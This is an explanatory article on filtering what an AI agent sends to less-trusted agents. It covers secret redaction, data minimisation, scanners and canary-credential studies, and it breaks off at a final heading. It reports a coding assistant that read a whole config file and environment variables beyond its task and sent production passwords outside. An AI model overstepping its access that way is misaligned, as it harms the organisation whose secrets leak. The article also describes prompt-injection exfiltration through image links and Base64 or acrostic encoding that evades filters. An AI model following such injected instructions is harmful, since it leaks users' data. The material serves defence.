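# Filtering what an AI agent sends to a less-trusted agent: redacting secrets, removing personal data and limiting length

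## What crosses the boundary, and who may read it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step towards a goal and carries it out by reading files, running commands or calling other services. Agents also ask other agents for help, and each request moves text from one organisation's control to another's. Outbound filtering inspects that text before it leaves and removes whatever the other side should not have. It grew out of data loss prevention, the tools companies use to try to stop employees from copying files to USB sticks or pasting passwords into private email.

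The sender is the agent that holds the data and writes the query, and the receiver is the less-trusted agent that gets it. The trust boundary between them is the point past which the sender's owner no longer controls who reads, keeps or passes on the text. An outbound filter is software on the sender's side that inspects each query and passes, changes or blocks it. Its most common operation is redaction, which means removing or replacing a detected piece of text. The filter has to act before the text is sent because organisations have little visibility once readable text has reached an outside AI service, as Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*.

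### What a query carries

Agents send data to outside models and agents mostly because those are more capable. Lower price is another reason, as is access to information that general models lack, such as a supplier's support agent may have about its product. In *Protect sensitive data from AI agents with a redaction proxy*, an OVHcloud engineer notes that frontier models run outside the user's own infrastructure, often under another country's law, and that any prompt from a coding agent could contain IP addresses, passwords or customer identifiers. If a model running on the owner's own machines is good enough for the job, using it avoids sending this data out.

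A query usually contains more than a typed question. It may include structured fields (a customer number, a date range), attachments such as a log file or a screenshot, and the arguments of a tool call, such as the search terms for a remote search function. It often includes the conversation history too. Many model interfaces keep no memory between requests, so the client program resends the whole conversation each time, including any password the user pasted earlier. A filter that reads only the prompt text misses the rest. Darinor's *How AI Agents Exfiltrate Data* (2026), a security blog post with more argument than data, argues that data loss prevention in general has the same problem, because agents move data through API calls, context windows and memory stores, which older tools do not monitor.

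The sender also cannot attach a standard instruction on how to treat the text. The two best-known protocols for this traffic are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. Neither has a privacy field, according to *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* (Rijo, 2026). A sender that wants to forbid storage has to write the request into the text and rely on the receiver to comply.

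An invented query will serve as the standard example. A hospital group's agent cannot get a database export to work and asks an outside coding agent for help:

> The export for Dana Whitfield (EMP-20417, the only cardiologist at our Oban clinic) fails. I ran PGPASSWORD=harbour-lamp psql -h db7.internal.

The query then includes a 40-character AWS secret key, the secret half of a credential for Amazon's cloud, which the agent picked up from a configuration file. The database password harbour-lamp and the AWS key are the query's two secrets, meaning strings that give access to something. The name and employee number are personal data. The phrase about the only cardiologist in Oban is an indirect identifier, a detail that identifies one person without naming them. The host name db7.internal doesn't give access by itself, but an intruder could use it to work out where to try the password.

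There is some evidence that such a query is realistic. Researchers studied routers, services that take a request for a model and forward it to a company that runs one. They put deliberately weak routers on the internet as decoys and watched what came through. VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* reports 99 exposed credentials in 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, across 398 projects. In 401 of the sessions the user had approved all tool use in advance, so probably nobody was reading along. The sample is unusual because it consists of whatever traffic ended up on a badly secured router, where careful users are surely rarer than elsewhere.

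### Accident, excess and deliberate encoding

*MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft list from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Three threats matter for a filter on outgoing text, and they differ in what the sender is doing.

In accidental disclosure, the sender doesn't mean to leak anything. While trying to get the export to work, the agent copies a command line from its context into the query with the password still in it, though the task doesn't require the password. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, says agents will send whatever they can read, including credentials. Accidental leaks are easier to filter because nobody has disguised the secret. In the query, the password harbour-lamp appears in plain text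 after a variable name that identifies it as a password.

An honest sender can also disclose more than the task needs without sending anything that looks forbidden. The coding agent needs the error message and perhaps the database version, but not the fact that the failing export belongs to a doctor, or which doctor. A hospital may be willing to publish Dana Whitfield's name and post on its website, so no list of banned strings would contain them. They are excessive here because the query doesn't require them, and a program that searches for patterns can't determine that, so a person or another system has to judge what the query requires.

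Deliberate encoding is a different problem, because an attacker has taken over the sender, usually through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. The developer Simon Willison, who collects such cases, describes a common form in which the attacker gets a chatbot to display an image whose web address contains the private data. Fetching the image sends the data to the attacker's server. A query to another agent can also carry private data out. In Base64, a standard way of writing bytes as letters and digits, the password harbour-lamp becomes aGFyYm91ci1sYW1w, and a filter that searches for the original finds nothing. A decoder catches Base64, but a sender under an attacker's control could also spread the password over the first letters of twelve ordinary sentences, or over its choice between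 synonyms. Such attacks are called encoded exfiltration. The message's capacity, the largest number of bits of hidden information that it can carry, matters more against them than any list of patterns.

What a filter's test results show depends on whether the sender was honest or compromised. How well the filter catches accidental leaks depends on how people and agents normally write passwords, while how well it stops an attacker depends on what the attacker knows about it. An attacker who can send many queries will learn how the filter works.

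### Who may be reading

How much harm a leaked item does depends on who receives it. The least harmful receiver only logs what it is sent. AI providers commonly store prompts and answers for operations, training, abuse monitoring or business purposes, and Cybernews reports that they keep them for days, months or indefinitely. Even if nobody at such a company ever looks at the query about Dana Whitfield, the AWS key is now stored where the hospital cannot delete it, and it works until someone revokes it.

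A breached receiver may also be well-meaning. The break-in can also happen at an intermediary that the sender's owner chose for convenience. On 21 October 2026, a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway between companies' programs and model vendors, appeared on the Python package index. According to techtrenches.dev's *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, the malicious version stole credentials and, where the gateway had a database, copied the tables containing every stored provider key.

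Some receivers pass text on to other companies. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined the web and mobile versions of nine conversational AI services and found that several disclosed conversation titles, prompts and screenshots to advertising and tracking companies, often with a persistent identifier for the user. Some also published links to conversations with no access control, so a tracker that received a link could read the whole conversation. These services are built for people, and an agent calling an API would encounter fewer trackers. But a receiver could still pass the agent's text on, and the sender's owner has an agreement with the first company at most.

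A hostile receiver may try to exploit what it is sent. The clearest figures come from the router study, which sent routers canary credentials, fake secrets that raise an alarm when anyone tries to use them. The sample was 28 paid and 400 free routers, according to VPNCentral. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that 17 of the free routers touched the planted AWS credentials, and that one router emptied an Ethereum wallet after the researchers let its private key pass through. The 17 are about 4% of the free routers, which is a lower bound on theft because a router that stores a key for later raises no alarm. Help Net Security also reports that a malicious router can behave normally in short tests and begin tampering in longer sessions.

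These receivers all look alike to the sender, because any of them may return a good answer about the failed export. A receiver can also suddenly become a different kind if someone steals the logs it had kept for harmless reasons.

### The Dragos experiment

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 19 November 2026) reports the largest public attempt to find out who reads prompts. Between July and November, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each carried a one-time web address, a fake login and an AWS key as bait, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. The AWS keys were real but opened empty accounts with full logging. No legitimate system had any reason to use them, so an attempt to do so meant that someone had got hold of the prompt. Each prompt's bait appeared nowhere else, so Dragos could tie each attempt to a specific prompt, model, router and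 privacy setting.

The team also mapped where requests travelled, using two methods described in KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address and the time. The team also sent slightly malformed requests. Each router wrapped the error message from the next system behind it, so the nested messages revealed the chain. Dragos traced about two thousand routes this way, and several hundred passed through a system it could not identify.

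Attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dates from mid-July. The largest involved a couple of hundred AWS keys, each sent in a single request to one provider during a few short windows in late October. The attackers took every request in those windows. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying traffic at the provider's entrance, though this is unconfirmed. If Dragos is right, a privacy setting that takes effect deeper in the system could not have protected those requests, according to KBY Technologies.

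The thieves tested some keys within hours, then listed storage buckets, searched Amazon's stores for further secrets, tried to switch on AI models at the account holder's expense and tried to create their own users to keep access. In all, they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. One attacker seems to have been inside two of the providers at once, because secrets from both turned up together on a single rented server. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) reports even faster attacks after leaving canary keys on decoy web servers. Six machines stole 53 of the keys over six days and tried each within ten seconds of taking it. Revoking a leaked key is still necessary, but a hospital that does so the next morning may well be too late.

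Customers' data was also exposed without a break-in. On an open marketplace for model access, resellers offered models at the lowest price, switched on ordinary request logging and kept what customers sent, and some then used it. One person on a home broadband line in France took the passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into a remote login. Dragos also found a router forwarding part of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. The operator has since said the forwarding has stopped.

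The other finding is that Zero Data Retention, a setting under which a provider does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them, failed in several ways. Moore's summary, as quoted by Cybernews, was that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the setting. Dragos also recorded a Chinese AI lab, which it does not name, opening the planted links. From July to October, the lab opened the links in over half of the test prompts its models received, and in about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. Prompts to American hosts that resell the lab's models set off the same scraper. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai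 had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy.

An attempt to log in with a planted key is hard to explain innocently. A fetched link is weaker evidence, because an automatic malware scanner would also fetch it, and a fetch within seconds of the request could happen even if nothing was stored. The Feishu link was opened after 24 days, which proves that one prompt was stored.

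OpenRouter, a large router, responded on 22 November. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company said it had removed three providers, withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, and notified customers whose data might be affected. An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. OpenRouter found no breach of its own company. By 1 December it had still not named the providers it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Three companies published their own accounts, and ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies them as the removed providers. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has confirmed this.

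Their accounts are still useful because each describes a different way that data got out. At Together AI, a coding agent exposed a repository credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July. At Phala, an attacker compromised a server that was processing requests on 21 and 22 October, possibly until 8 November, and took application credentials from it. At Novita, a routing mistake rather than an intruder sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own interface from 28 May to 11 November.

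As Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* rightly says, the experiment does not show that all AI providers disclose their customers' conversations. Nor does it give a meaningful rate of theft. A couple of hundred stolen keys out of nearly two million prompts is about one in ten thousand, but the thefts clustered at particular providers in particular hours, and for a customer in one of the late-October windows the rate was 100%. The method can also miss thefts. A used canary proves that someone had the prompt, but a thief who copies source code and ignores AWS keys leaves no trace. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests along with the bait, which is plausible but inferred. The prompts contained secrets by design, so the experiment tests receivers and can't measure how often senders include secrets by mistake.

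### Recall, precision and leak rate

If the sender's owner cannot tell which kind of receiver is listening, they can only control what is sent, and they need to measure how well the filter does that. Recall is the share of truly sensitive items that a detector finds, TP / (TP + FN). Precision is the share of its detections that are truly sensitive, TP / (TP + FP). Here TP is the number of correct detections, FN the number of sensitive items missed, and FP the number of harmless strings flagged. Leak rate is the share of labelled sensitive items that still reach the receiver after filtering.

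Suppose that a person labels six sensitive items in the hospital's query and that a detector then flags five strings:

| String in the query | Sensitive? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana Whitfield | yes | yes |
| EMP-20417 | yes | yes |
| the only cardiologist at our Oban clinic | yes | no |
| harbour-lamp | yes | no |
| db7.internal | yes | yes |
| the AWS secret key | yes | yes |
| psql | no | yes |

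The detector found four of the six sensitive items, so its recall is 67%. Four of its five detections were right, so its precision is 80%. Wrongly flagging psql, the name of a database program, exposes no private data but makes the question harder to answer. Flagging every word would raise recall to 100% but make the message useless.

If the filter removes everything that the detector flagged, two of the six items get through and the leak rate is 33%, which is one minus recall. The leak rate can be higher than one minus recall when the filter skips part of the message. If the employee number also appears in the conversation history, which this filter does not read, recall on the prompt text is still 67%, but three of the six items reach the receiver and the leak rate is 50%. The leak rate describes what the receiver got, so a test has to measure it on the complete outgoing message.

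Both figures count every item equally, although some leaks do more harm than others. A detector that caught the password harbour-lamp and missed db7.internal would score the same here but leave the hospital much safer. A compromised sender can also evade the count by encoding a secret. If it writes the password in Base64, as aGFyYm91ci1sYW1w, a test that searches the outgoing text for the six labelled strings records no leak of the password, but the receiver can decode it with one line of code.

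## Deciding what the other agent needs

The sender's first task, before any detector runs, is to leave out what the other agent doesn't need. A password that is not in the query can't leak from it, in plain text or in Base64. This approach follows data minimisation, the principle in European privacy law that an organisation should process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose.

The sender has three options. The least revealing is to answer the question itself, with a model that runs on its owner's machines. The hospital's agent may well manage this, because psql is a common program with plenty of public documentation on its errors. If it can't, it can ask a general question, such as what usually makes a psql export of a single record fail, which contains none of the six sensitive items. The sender should forward details of the case only if the general answer doesn't help, and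 then only the details on which the answer depends. In the standard example, the sender forwarded six unnecessary sensitive items and left out the error message, which the answer depended on.

### Asking through a local model

Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) built *PAPILLON*, an early system for querying a remote model while sharing fewer details. A small trusted model on the user's side reads the request and writes a new prompt for a stronger remote model. The local model then combines the remote model's answer with the original request to write a reply. They call this privacy-conscious delegation. They tested it with Llama-3.1-8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one, using 237 requests containing personal data that people had sent to ChatGPT. A language model judged whether each new reply was at least as good as the one the user had originally received.

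| What the remote model received | Replies judged at least as good | Personal details leaked |
|---|---|---|
| The full request | 88.2% | 100% |
| A prompt written by the local model | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Nothing (the local model answered alone) | 81.5% | 0% |
| The request with personal details blanked out | 77.2% | 0% |

Blanking out the personal details gave worse replies than using the local model alone. Delegation did better than both, but it beat the local model by four percentage points, or about ten requests out of 237. Human raters also agreed with the judge's quality verdicts only about two-thirds of the time.

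Some of the new prompts asked for the wrong thing. When a user wanted an email rewritten, the local model sent the remote one a question about cheap transport. The choice of local model also made a large difference. Mistral-Small let through 27.4% of the personal details. It removed people's names more reliably than nationalities or company names, and it was less reliable when the text was about someone other than the user. This last weakness matters more for agents than for the chatbot users in the test, because an agent's queries are mostly about other people.

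### Why a list of data types is not enough

Working out which details an answer depends on is harder than searching for names and numbers. Much of the research draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is proper when it follows the norms of its setting. Five things describe a flow: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is, and under what conditions it is shared (the "transmission principle"). A family doctor may properly tell a cardiologist about a patient's heart condition in confidence. Giving the patient's employer the same information breaks the norm, but a list of forbidden data types can't distinguish the two cases because it covers only one of the five.

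*Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) applies the theory to delegation by letting a detail go to the remote model only if that model needs it for the task. The paper's example is a peanut allergy, which belongs in a request for hiking snacks but not in a request for a script that renames files. A fixed list of sensitive details would have to treat the allergy the same way in both requests.

On the hospital's query, such a list removes both too little and too much. It leaves in "the only cardiologist at our Oban clinic", because the phrase isn't a name, a number or an address. It also deletes EMP-20417. If the export fails because a script accepts only digits in staff numbers, the letters and the hyphen cause the fault, and a coding agent that receives [ID_1] in their place can't find it. The agent doesn't need the actual number, only a description such as "three letters, a hyphen and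 five digits", but a rule that only recognises and deletes staff numbers can't produce one.

Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, try to measure the risk from phrases like the one about the cardiologist by estimating k, the number of people who match everything a query discloses. A language model estimates the size of a starting population and the share of it with each trait, and a program multiplies the numbers. For the hospital's query, k is 1 even without the name. They then tuned PAPILLON's prompts to raise both k and answer quality. The estimated k hardly changed. Leakage of ordinary personal data fell from 29% to 11% with one local model (Llama-3.2-3B) but rose from 35% to 67% with another (Qwen-2.5-7B), perhaps because the tuning did not penalise such leakage. They also did not calibrate k against real population statistics, so an estimate of 1,000 people is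 only a model's guess.

### Training a model to leave things out

*Privacy-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach a local agent which personal data it can replace and which the task needs. Huang and colleagues took a similar approach in June 2026 but based it on the necessity rule, so they first needed a test set for that rule.

DelegateCI-Bench has 3,167 requests, each with two lists of marked phrases: the essential details that the answer needs and the sensitive details that it doesn't. Real requests of this kind are scarce, so most of the set is synthetic. A program draws a subject area, a task and the two lists, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a natural request that contains everything on them. GPT-4o then sorts the details again from the finished request alone, and the request stays in the set if the two sortings largely agree. Another 345 requests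 come from real ChatGPT conversations. The remaining 950 are medical exam questions with irrelevant personal details added, in which the answer depends on sensitive facts such as symptoms. The labels simplify real requests. For code generation, for instance, the program treats every sensitive detail as unnecessary, and the staff number shows that this is too simple.

The rewriter is a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B. For each request it writes eight versions, a formula scores them, and training makes the versions that beat the group's average more likely. The score R of a version y is

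R(y) = −1 if any non-essential detail survives, and otherwise

R(y) = ρ^α × min(1, exp(1 − |y| / ℓ*))

where ρ is the share of essential details that survive, α is a constant between 0 and 1, |y| is the version's length and ℓ* is a target length for that request. A detail counts as surviving if all its words appear in the version or if a similarity measure finds its meaning there. Take α as 0.5 and a version that keeps two of four essential details. It scores 0.71 at the target length and 0.26 at twice that length. With one non-essential detail in it, it scores −1 however useful it is. The length term is there because a model could otherwise pad its text in the hope of covering more essential details by luck.

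On requests held back from training, the rewriter let a non-essential detail through in 8.0% of general requests and 4.2% of medical ones. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data by type, let one through in 89.6% of the general requests. With GPT-4o as the remote model, delegation made answers 6.6 to 12.5 points more useful on average than the local model's own, and the smallest local model gained most. But Presidio did better on the medical requests. It let a non-essential detail through in 1.8% of them, kept 95% of the essential details compared with the rewriter's 71%, and led to more correct answers than the rewriter with two of the three local models. Part of the reason may be that Presidio's answers came straight from GPT-4o, without passing through a small model that could introduce errors.

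Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini look for any kind of leak, not just the labelled phrases. It found at least one in 68.4% of the rewrites, compared with 70% to 86% for the three competing systems. The most common kind, found in 39.6% of the rewrites, was a combination of harmless-looking clues that together point to a small group. The answer may have needed some of those clues, so these leaks are not necessarily all mistakes. Even so, the 8% figure is a poor measure of anonymity. Huang and colleagues claim the lowest combined rate of direct and paraphrased leaks, but their figures add up to 25.2% for their own system and 20.0% for PAPILLON.

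The rewriter made up a sensitive detail in 6.6% of cases. For example, it added a pet Chihuahua to a question about a child who suddenly turned pale. That addition doesn't expose anyone, but an invented symptom could lead to a wrong answer.

### How much a query can lose

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) measured how much of a request is unnecessary. Each sensitive phrase could be kept, made vaguer ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or removed. The search starts from the most heavily stripped version and restores detail to one phrase at a time, one level per step, trying the more private versions first. It stops when the model's answer is about as good as its answer to the full request. The hospital's six items would give at most 3^6 = 729 versions.

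On real chat requests, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the sensitive phrases and needed only 5.7% in full. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, could do without 19.3% and needed 69.7% in full. This is convenient because the strong models that people reach over a network need the least sensitive information. It is unclear how far this holds for coding agents, since the researchers left out requests that were mostly code.

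The search can't serve as a filter because it has to send the receiver the full request to learn how good an answer to aim for. A real sender has to predict the search's result, and models do this badly. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to choose the actions directly, the models mostly disclosed more than the search had found necessary, and they tended to make phrases vaguer when they could have removed them. Making a phrase vaguer also protects it less than removing it does. Two other models acting as attackers recovered 5.6% to 14.9% of the vaguer phrases, depending on the dataset, and 2.7% to 7.7% of the removed ones.

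A third option is to replace a detail with an invented one. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (September 2026), Liu, Xie and colleagues took 384 requests, each with exactly five sensitive statements. They removed or replaced one statement at a time and had a reward model, a model trained to score answers, rate the difference. When the user wanted a task carried out, inventing a health detail scored 14 points worse than removing it, because the remote model built its answer on the false detail. When the user wanted emotional support, inventing a health detail scored 1.6 points better than removing it. The scale has no natural unit, and 384 requests spread over six purposes and seven kinds of data leave few examples of each pairing, so the large difference deserves more trust than the small one. The result suggests that a made-up staff number is risky for the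 hospital, because if the invented number is all digits, the coding agent will look for the fault in the wrong place.

They also removed statements in pairs and found that some details can be inferred from each other. Deleting "student" achieves little if the request still mentions studying. The doctor's name and the phrase about the only cardiologist are also such a pair, so a filter has to remove both to protect anyone.

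Liu and colleagues then trained a local model, Veilmind-4B, to keep, remove or replace each detail in a request and to restore the real details in the answer. On 200 manually checked requests, its privacy setting let 40.5% of the sensitive statements through, and 66% of the answers were at least as good as the originals. Its utility setting raised the share of such answers to 87% but let 72.8% of the sensitive statements through. Some of the leakage occurred because the model detected only about 73% of the sensitive statements. PAPILLON leaked less (32.3%) but matched the original answer only 24% of the time. On PAPILLON's own test set, Liu and colleagues measured its usefulness at 24.9%, while its developers had measured 85.5%. These percentages depend on the judge and the set-up, so comparing them across papers is unreliable.

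The judge also sometimes scored too leniently. One user wanted the most scenic drive from Belgrade to Rome. Veilmind-4B sent the remote model a query about travelling from "a city in the Balkans" to "a city in Italy", and the reply suggested an overnight ferry. The final answer still included the ferry, and the judge gave it full marks.

All these methods rely on a model to judge what is necessary, so an attacker who takes over that model through prompt injection can make it treat everything as necessary.

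### Keeping credentials out of the context

A simpler method works for secrets and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A receiver almost never needs a password's value to give advice, and the sending model doesn't need it either. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, a vendor's blog post, describes a design in which the model decides what to do, and ordinary program code holds the credential and carries out the action. In the post's example, a model sends phone notifications through a service that requires a key. In the faulty version, the model has to supply the key with each call, so the developer writes it into the model's instructions. In the corrected version, the model supplies only the target device and the message, and the code fetches the key, makes the authenticated call and returns the result.

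The hospital could give its agent a function that takes a staff number and runs the export. The function would read the password, harbour-lamp, from a password store and connect to the database itself. The agent couldn't paste the password into a query because it would never have the password in its context. For the same reason, an attacker who controlled the agent couldn't make it send the password out, even in encoded form. The attacker could still make the agent call the function, so the function should do no more than the job requires. It also has to keep the password out of any error message it returns.

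TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that shared more than its task required, in an incident that the security company NordLayer found with its own monitoring product. An engineer had told the assistant to review proposed changes to a program. The assistant needed one GitLab access token, and the project's instructions directed it to a configuration file that also held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then admitted the leak and recommended replacing the credentials. Such a leak doesn't require a second agent, because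 if an assistant's own model runs elsewhere, everything the assistant reads crosses the trust boundary.

Auth0's post lists environment variables as a suitable place for secrets, which is true if the model can only call fixed functions. An agent that can run commands can print them, so the component with the credential should then run under a separate account or on a separate machine. The post rightly warns against relying on ignore files. These files list what a coding agent should not open, so they have no effect on a secret that the program itself puts into the model's instructions.

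### Follow-up questions

The coding agent will often respond to a careful first query by asking for the error message, then perhaps for the command, the configuration file and an example of a record that fails. Each answer may pass the necessity test by itself, but the receiver can combine them. Suppose the hospital group has 4,000 employees. Once the sender mentions that the record belongs to a doctor, it could be any of 400 people. Mentioning "cardiologist" narrows the group to 12, and mentioning "Oban" narrows it to one, though no message has named anybody. A hostile receiver can draw out such details on purpose by insisting that it can't help without whatever the sender held back.

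How often this works is unknown because the main studies cover only the first message. PAPILLON and *Privacy-R1* handle only single requests, Huang and colleagues did not model links between queries, and Liu and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work.

A sensible precaution is to judge each reply together with everything the sender has already sent to the same receiver. A filter that keeps this record could let through either "cardiologist" or "Oban" but not both. The record should also cover any receivers that pool their data, but the sender often can't tell which ones do. The sender can also treat each question as a new decision with the same three options. If the coding agent asks for the configuration file, the hospital's agent can look up the relevant setting itself and report only that. A fixed form for queries would limit the exchange further.

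## Finding keys and passwords

A sender that tries to leave secrets out will still sometimes copy one into a query, so the outbound filter has to search the finished text. Programs called secret scanners do this, but developers built them mainly to check source code before anyone publishes it, and most of the evidence on how well they work comes from source code. Hardly any comes from agents' queries, which mix sentences, commands, log lines and configuration. A scanner that does well on one of these can fail on another, so the recall figures below are only a rough guide to what an outbound filter would catch.

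### Key formats and nearby words

The simplest method is to search for the format of a known type of key. Many services start their keys with a fixed prefix, such as ghp_ for GitHub's personal access tokens, AIza for Google's keys and AKIA for most AWS access key IDs. The scanner checks the text against a list of regular expressions, which describe text patterns. The expression for AWS might match AKIA followed by exactly sixteen capital letters or digits. Few ordinary strings look like this, so a match is nearly always a real key ID or an example of one.

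This method can't find a secret that has no fixed shape, and neither secret in the hospital's query has one. A password like harbour-lamp can be any text. An AWS secret key is 40 mixed characters with no prefix, unlike the key ID that goes with it. A rule for any 40-character string would also match the commit hashes that the version-control program git uses to label each version of a project. The method also can't find a new type of key until someone writes a rule for it.

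For such secrets, a scanner can check nearby words. A rule may flag any value that follows PASSWORD= or TOKEN=, or a 40-character string close to the word "aws". *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a scanner for web traffic with 134 rules that rely on a vendor's key format and 52 that also need a vendor's keyword near the value.

A keyword rule could find harbour-lamp, because the password follows PGPASSWORD=, the variable from which PostgreSQL's programs read a password. But a rule that matches PASSWORD= only at the start of a word would miss it, because the letters PG come first. Command options are harder to match, since -p introduces a password in mysql but a port number in psql. A keyword rule would also miss the password in a sentence such as "try harbour-lamp, it worked yesterday", which has no keyword to match.

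### Measuring randomness

Another method measures how random a string looks. Keys that a computer generates use many different characters about equally often, while words repeat a few. The usual measure is Shannon entropy per character:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. The scanner cuts the text into strings, computes H for each and flags those above a threshold.

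The password harbour-lamp has twelve characters. The letters a and r occur twice each, so p is 2/12 for both, and the other eight characters occur once, so p is 1/12 for each of them. This gives

H = 2 × (2/12) × log₂ 6 + 8 × (1/12) × log₂ 12 = 0.86 + 2.39 = 3.25 bits.

Other strings in the hospital's query come out close to it:

| String | Length | Different characters | Entropy per character |
|---|---|---|---|
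| EMP-20417 | 9 | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| harbour-lamp | 12 | 10 | 3.25 bits |
| cardiologist | 12 | 10 | 3.25 bits |
| db7.internal | 12 | 11 | 3.42 bits |
| a typical AWS secret key | 40 | about 30 | about 4.8 bits |

An entropy threshold can easily pick out the AWS key, but no threshold can separate the password from "cardiologist", because the two have exactly the same entropy.

A common threshold is 4.5 bits. Yelp's open-source scanner detect-secrets uses it by default for strings in the Base64 alphabet, as did the original version of TruffleHog, another widely used scanner. A string with k different characters has an entropy of at most log₂ k, reached when each occurs equally often. Since 2^4.5 is about 22.6, a string needs at least 23 different characters to exceed the threshold, so a password of 22 characters or fewer can never trigger it, even if it was generated at random. A hexadecimal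 key has only sixteen possible characters and can't exceed 4 bits at any length, so both tools apply a separate limit of 3 bits to hexadecimal strings. SecretSifter's default of 3.5 bits requires at least twelve different characters, and harbour-lamp has ten.

Passwords like this one are common. In *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, Biringa and Kul (2025) used CredData, a public collection of credentials that developers left in code. They count a secret as a password if it is short and has less than 3.5 bits of entropy, or if the name of its variable suggests a password. Passwords make up 30% of the 4,583 credentials, more than any other type.

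### Checksums and live tests

A scanner can also check strings that another method has found. Some issuers build a checksum, a few characters computed from the rest, into their keys. In a GitHub token, it is the last six characters. A scanner can recompute the checksum and dismiss a string as a false match if it has the right prefix but the wrong checksum, as an invented example in a manual would. This needs no network connection and takes almost no time. It doesn't work for passwords, which have no checksum, and it would wrongly dismiss a real token that had lost its last few characters.

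A live test tries the key on the service that issued it, usually with a harmless request such as asking AWS whose key it is. If the request succeeds, the string is a secret, but it may still be one if the request fails. The security company GitGuardian searched GitHub for credentials in the settings files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It found 31,088 different credentials, of which 5,343 worked when it detected them, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). A filter that removed only working keys would have let the other 83% through. Many of those had presumably expired, but a live test can also fail because the service is down or accepts the key only from certain addresses. A test from outside the hospital's network could not confirm harbour-lamp, because db7.internal is reachable only from inside.

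Live tests also carry risks in an outbound filter. They delay the query, and repeated failed logins may lock an account. If the scanner tries the wrong service, it leaks the secret to another company. A live test would set off any canary credential the organisation had planted. The results help the organisation decide which keys to revoke first, but a failed test is a poor reason to let a string through.

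### Matching secrets the organisation already holds

All the methods above use a string's appearance or surroundings to identify possible secrets. An organisation has a list of its own passwords, so the filter can search each query for them directly.

The organisation takes each secret from its password store and computes a fingerprint, a short code that is always the same for the same input. The filter stores the fingerprints and the lengths of the secrets. For each query, it takes every run of characters of those lengths, computes the run's fingerprint and looks it up. To find the 12-character secret harbour-lamp, it checks characters 1 to 12, then 2 to 13, and so on to the end. With secrets of 30 different lengths, a 2,000-character query has just under 60,000 runs, which a computer can check in well under a second.

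The filter stores fingerprints of passwords so that a thief who breaks into it doesn't get every password. The organisation should make these fingerprints with a hash function that also depends on a secret key, and store the key separately. With an ordinary hash function, the thief could hash millions of likely passwords and see which ones match the stored fingerprints.

Exact matching finds harbour-lamp in any sentence, regardless of its entropy or whether a keyword appears nearby. It produces false alarms only when a secret is also an ordinary word. If somebody's password is "welcome", the filter will remove that word wherever it appears, and anyone who notices will learn the password. An attacker who controls the sender could also submit guesses and see which ones the filter removes. The organisation should therefore replace short or common passwords rather than add them to the list.

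Exact matching misses any secret that isn't on the list, such as a user's private password, a supplier's key or a token that a program created a minute ago. It also misses a listed secret in any altered form, such as one encoded in Base64 or split by a line break. Its recall for plain text depends on how complete the list is, which will vary widely between organisations. None of the studies described below tested exact matching.

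### How the next character can hide a key

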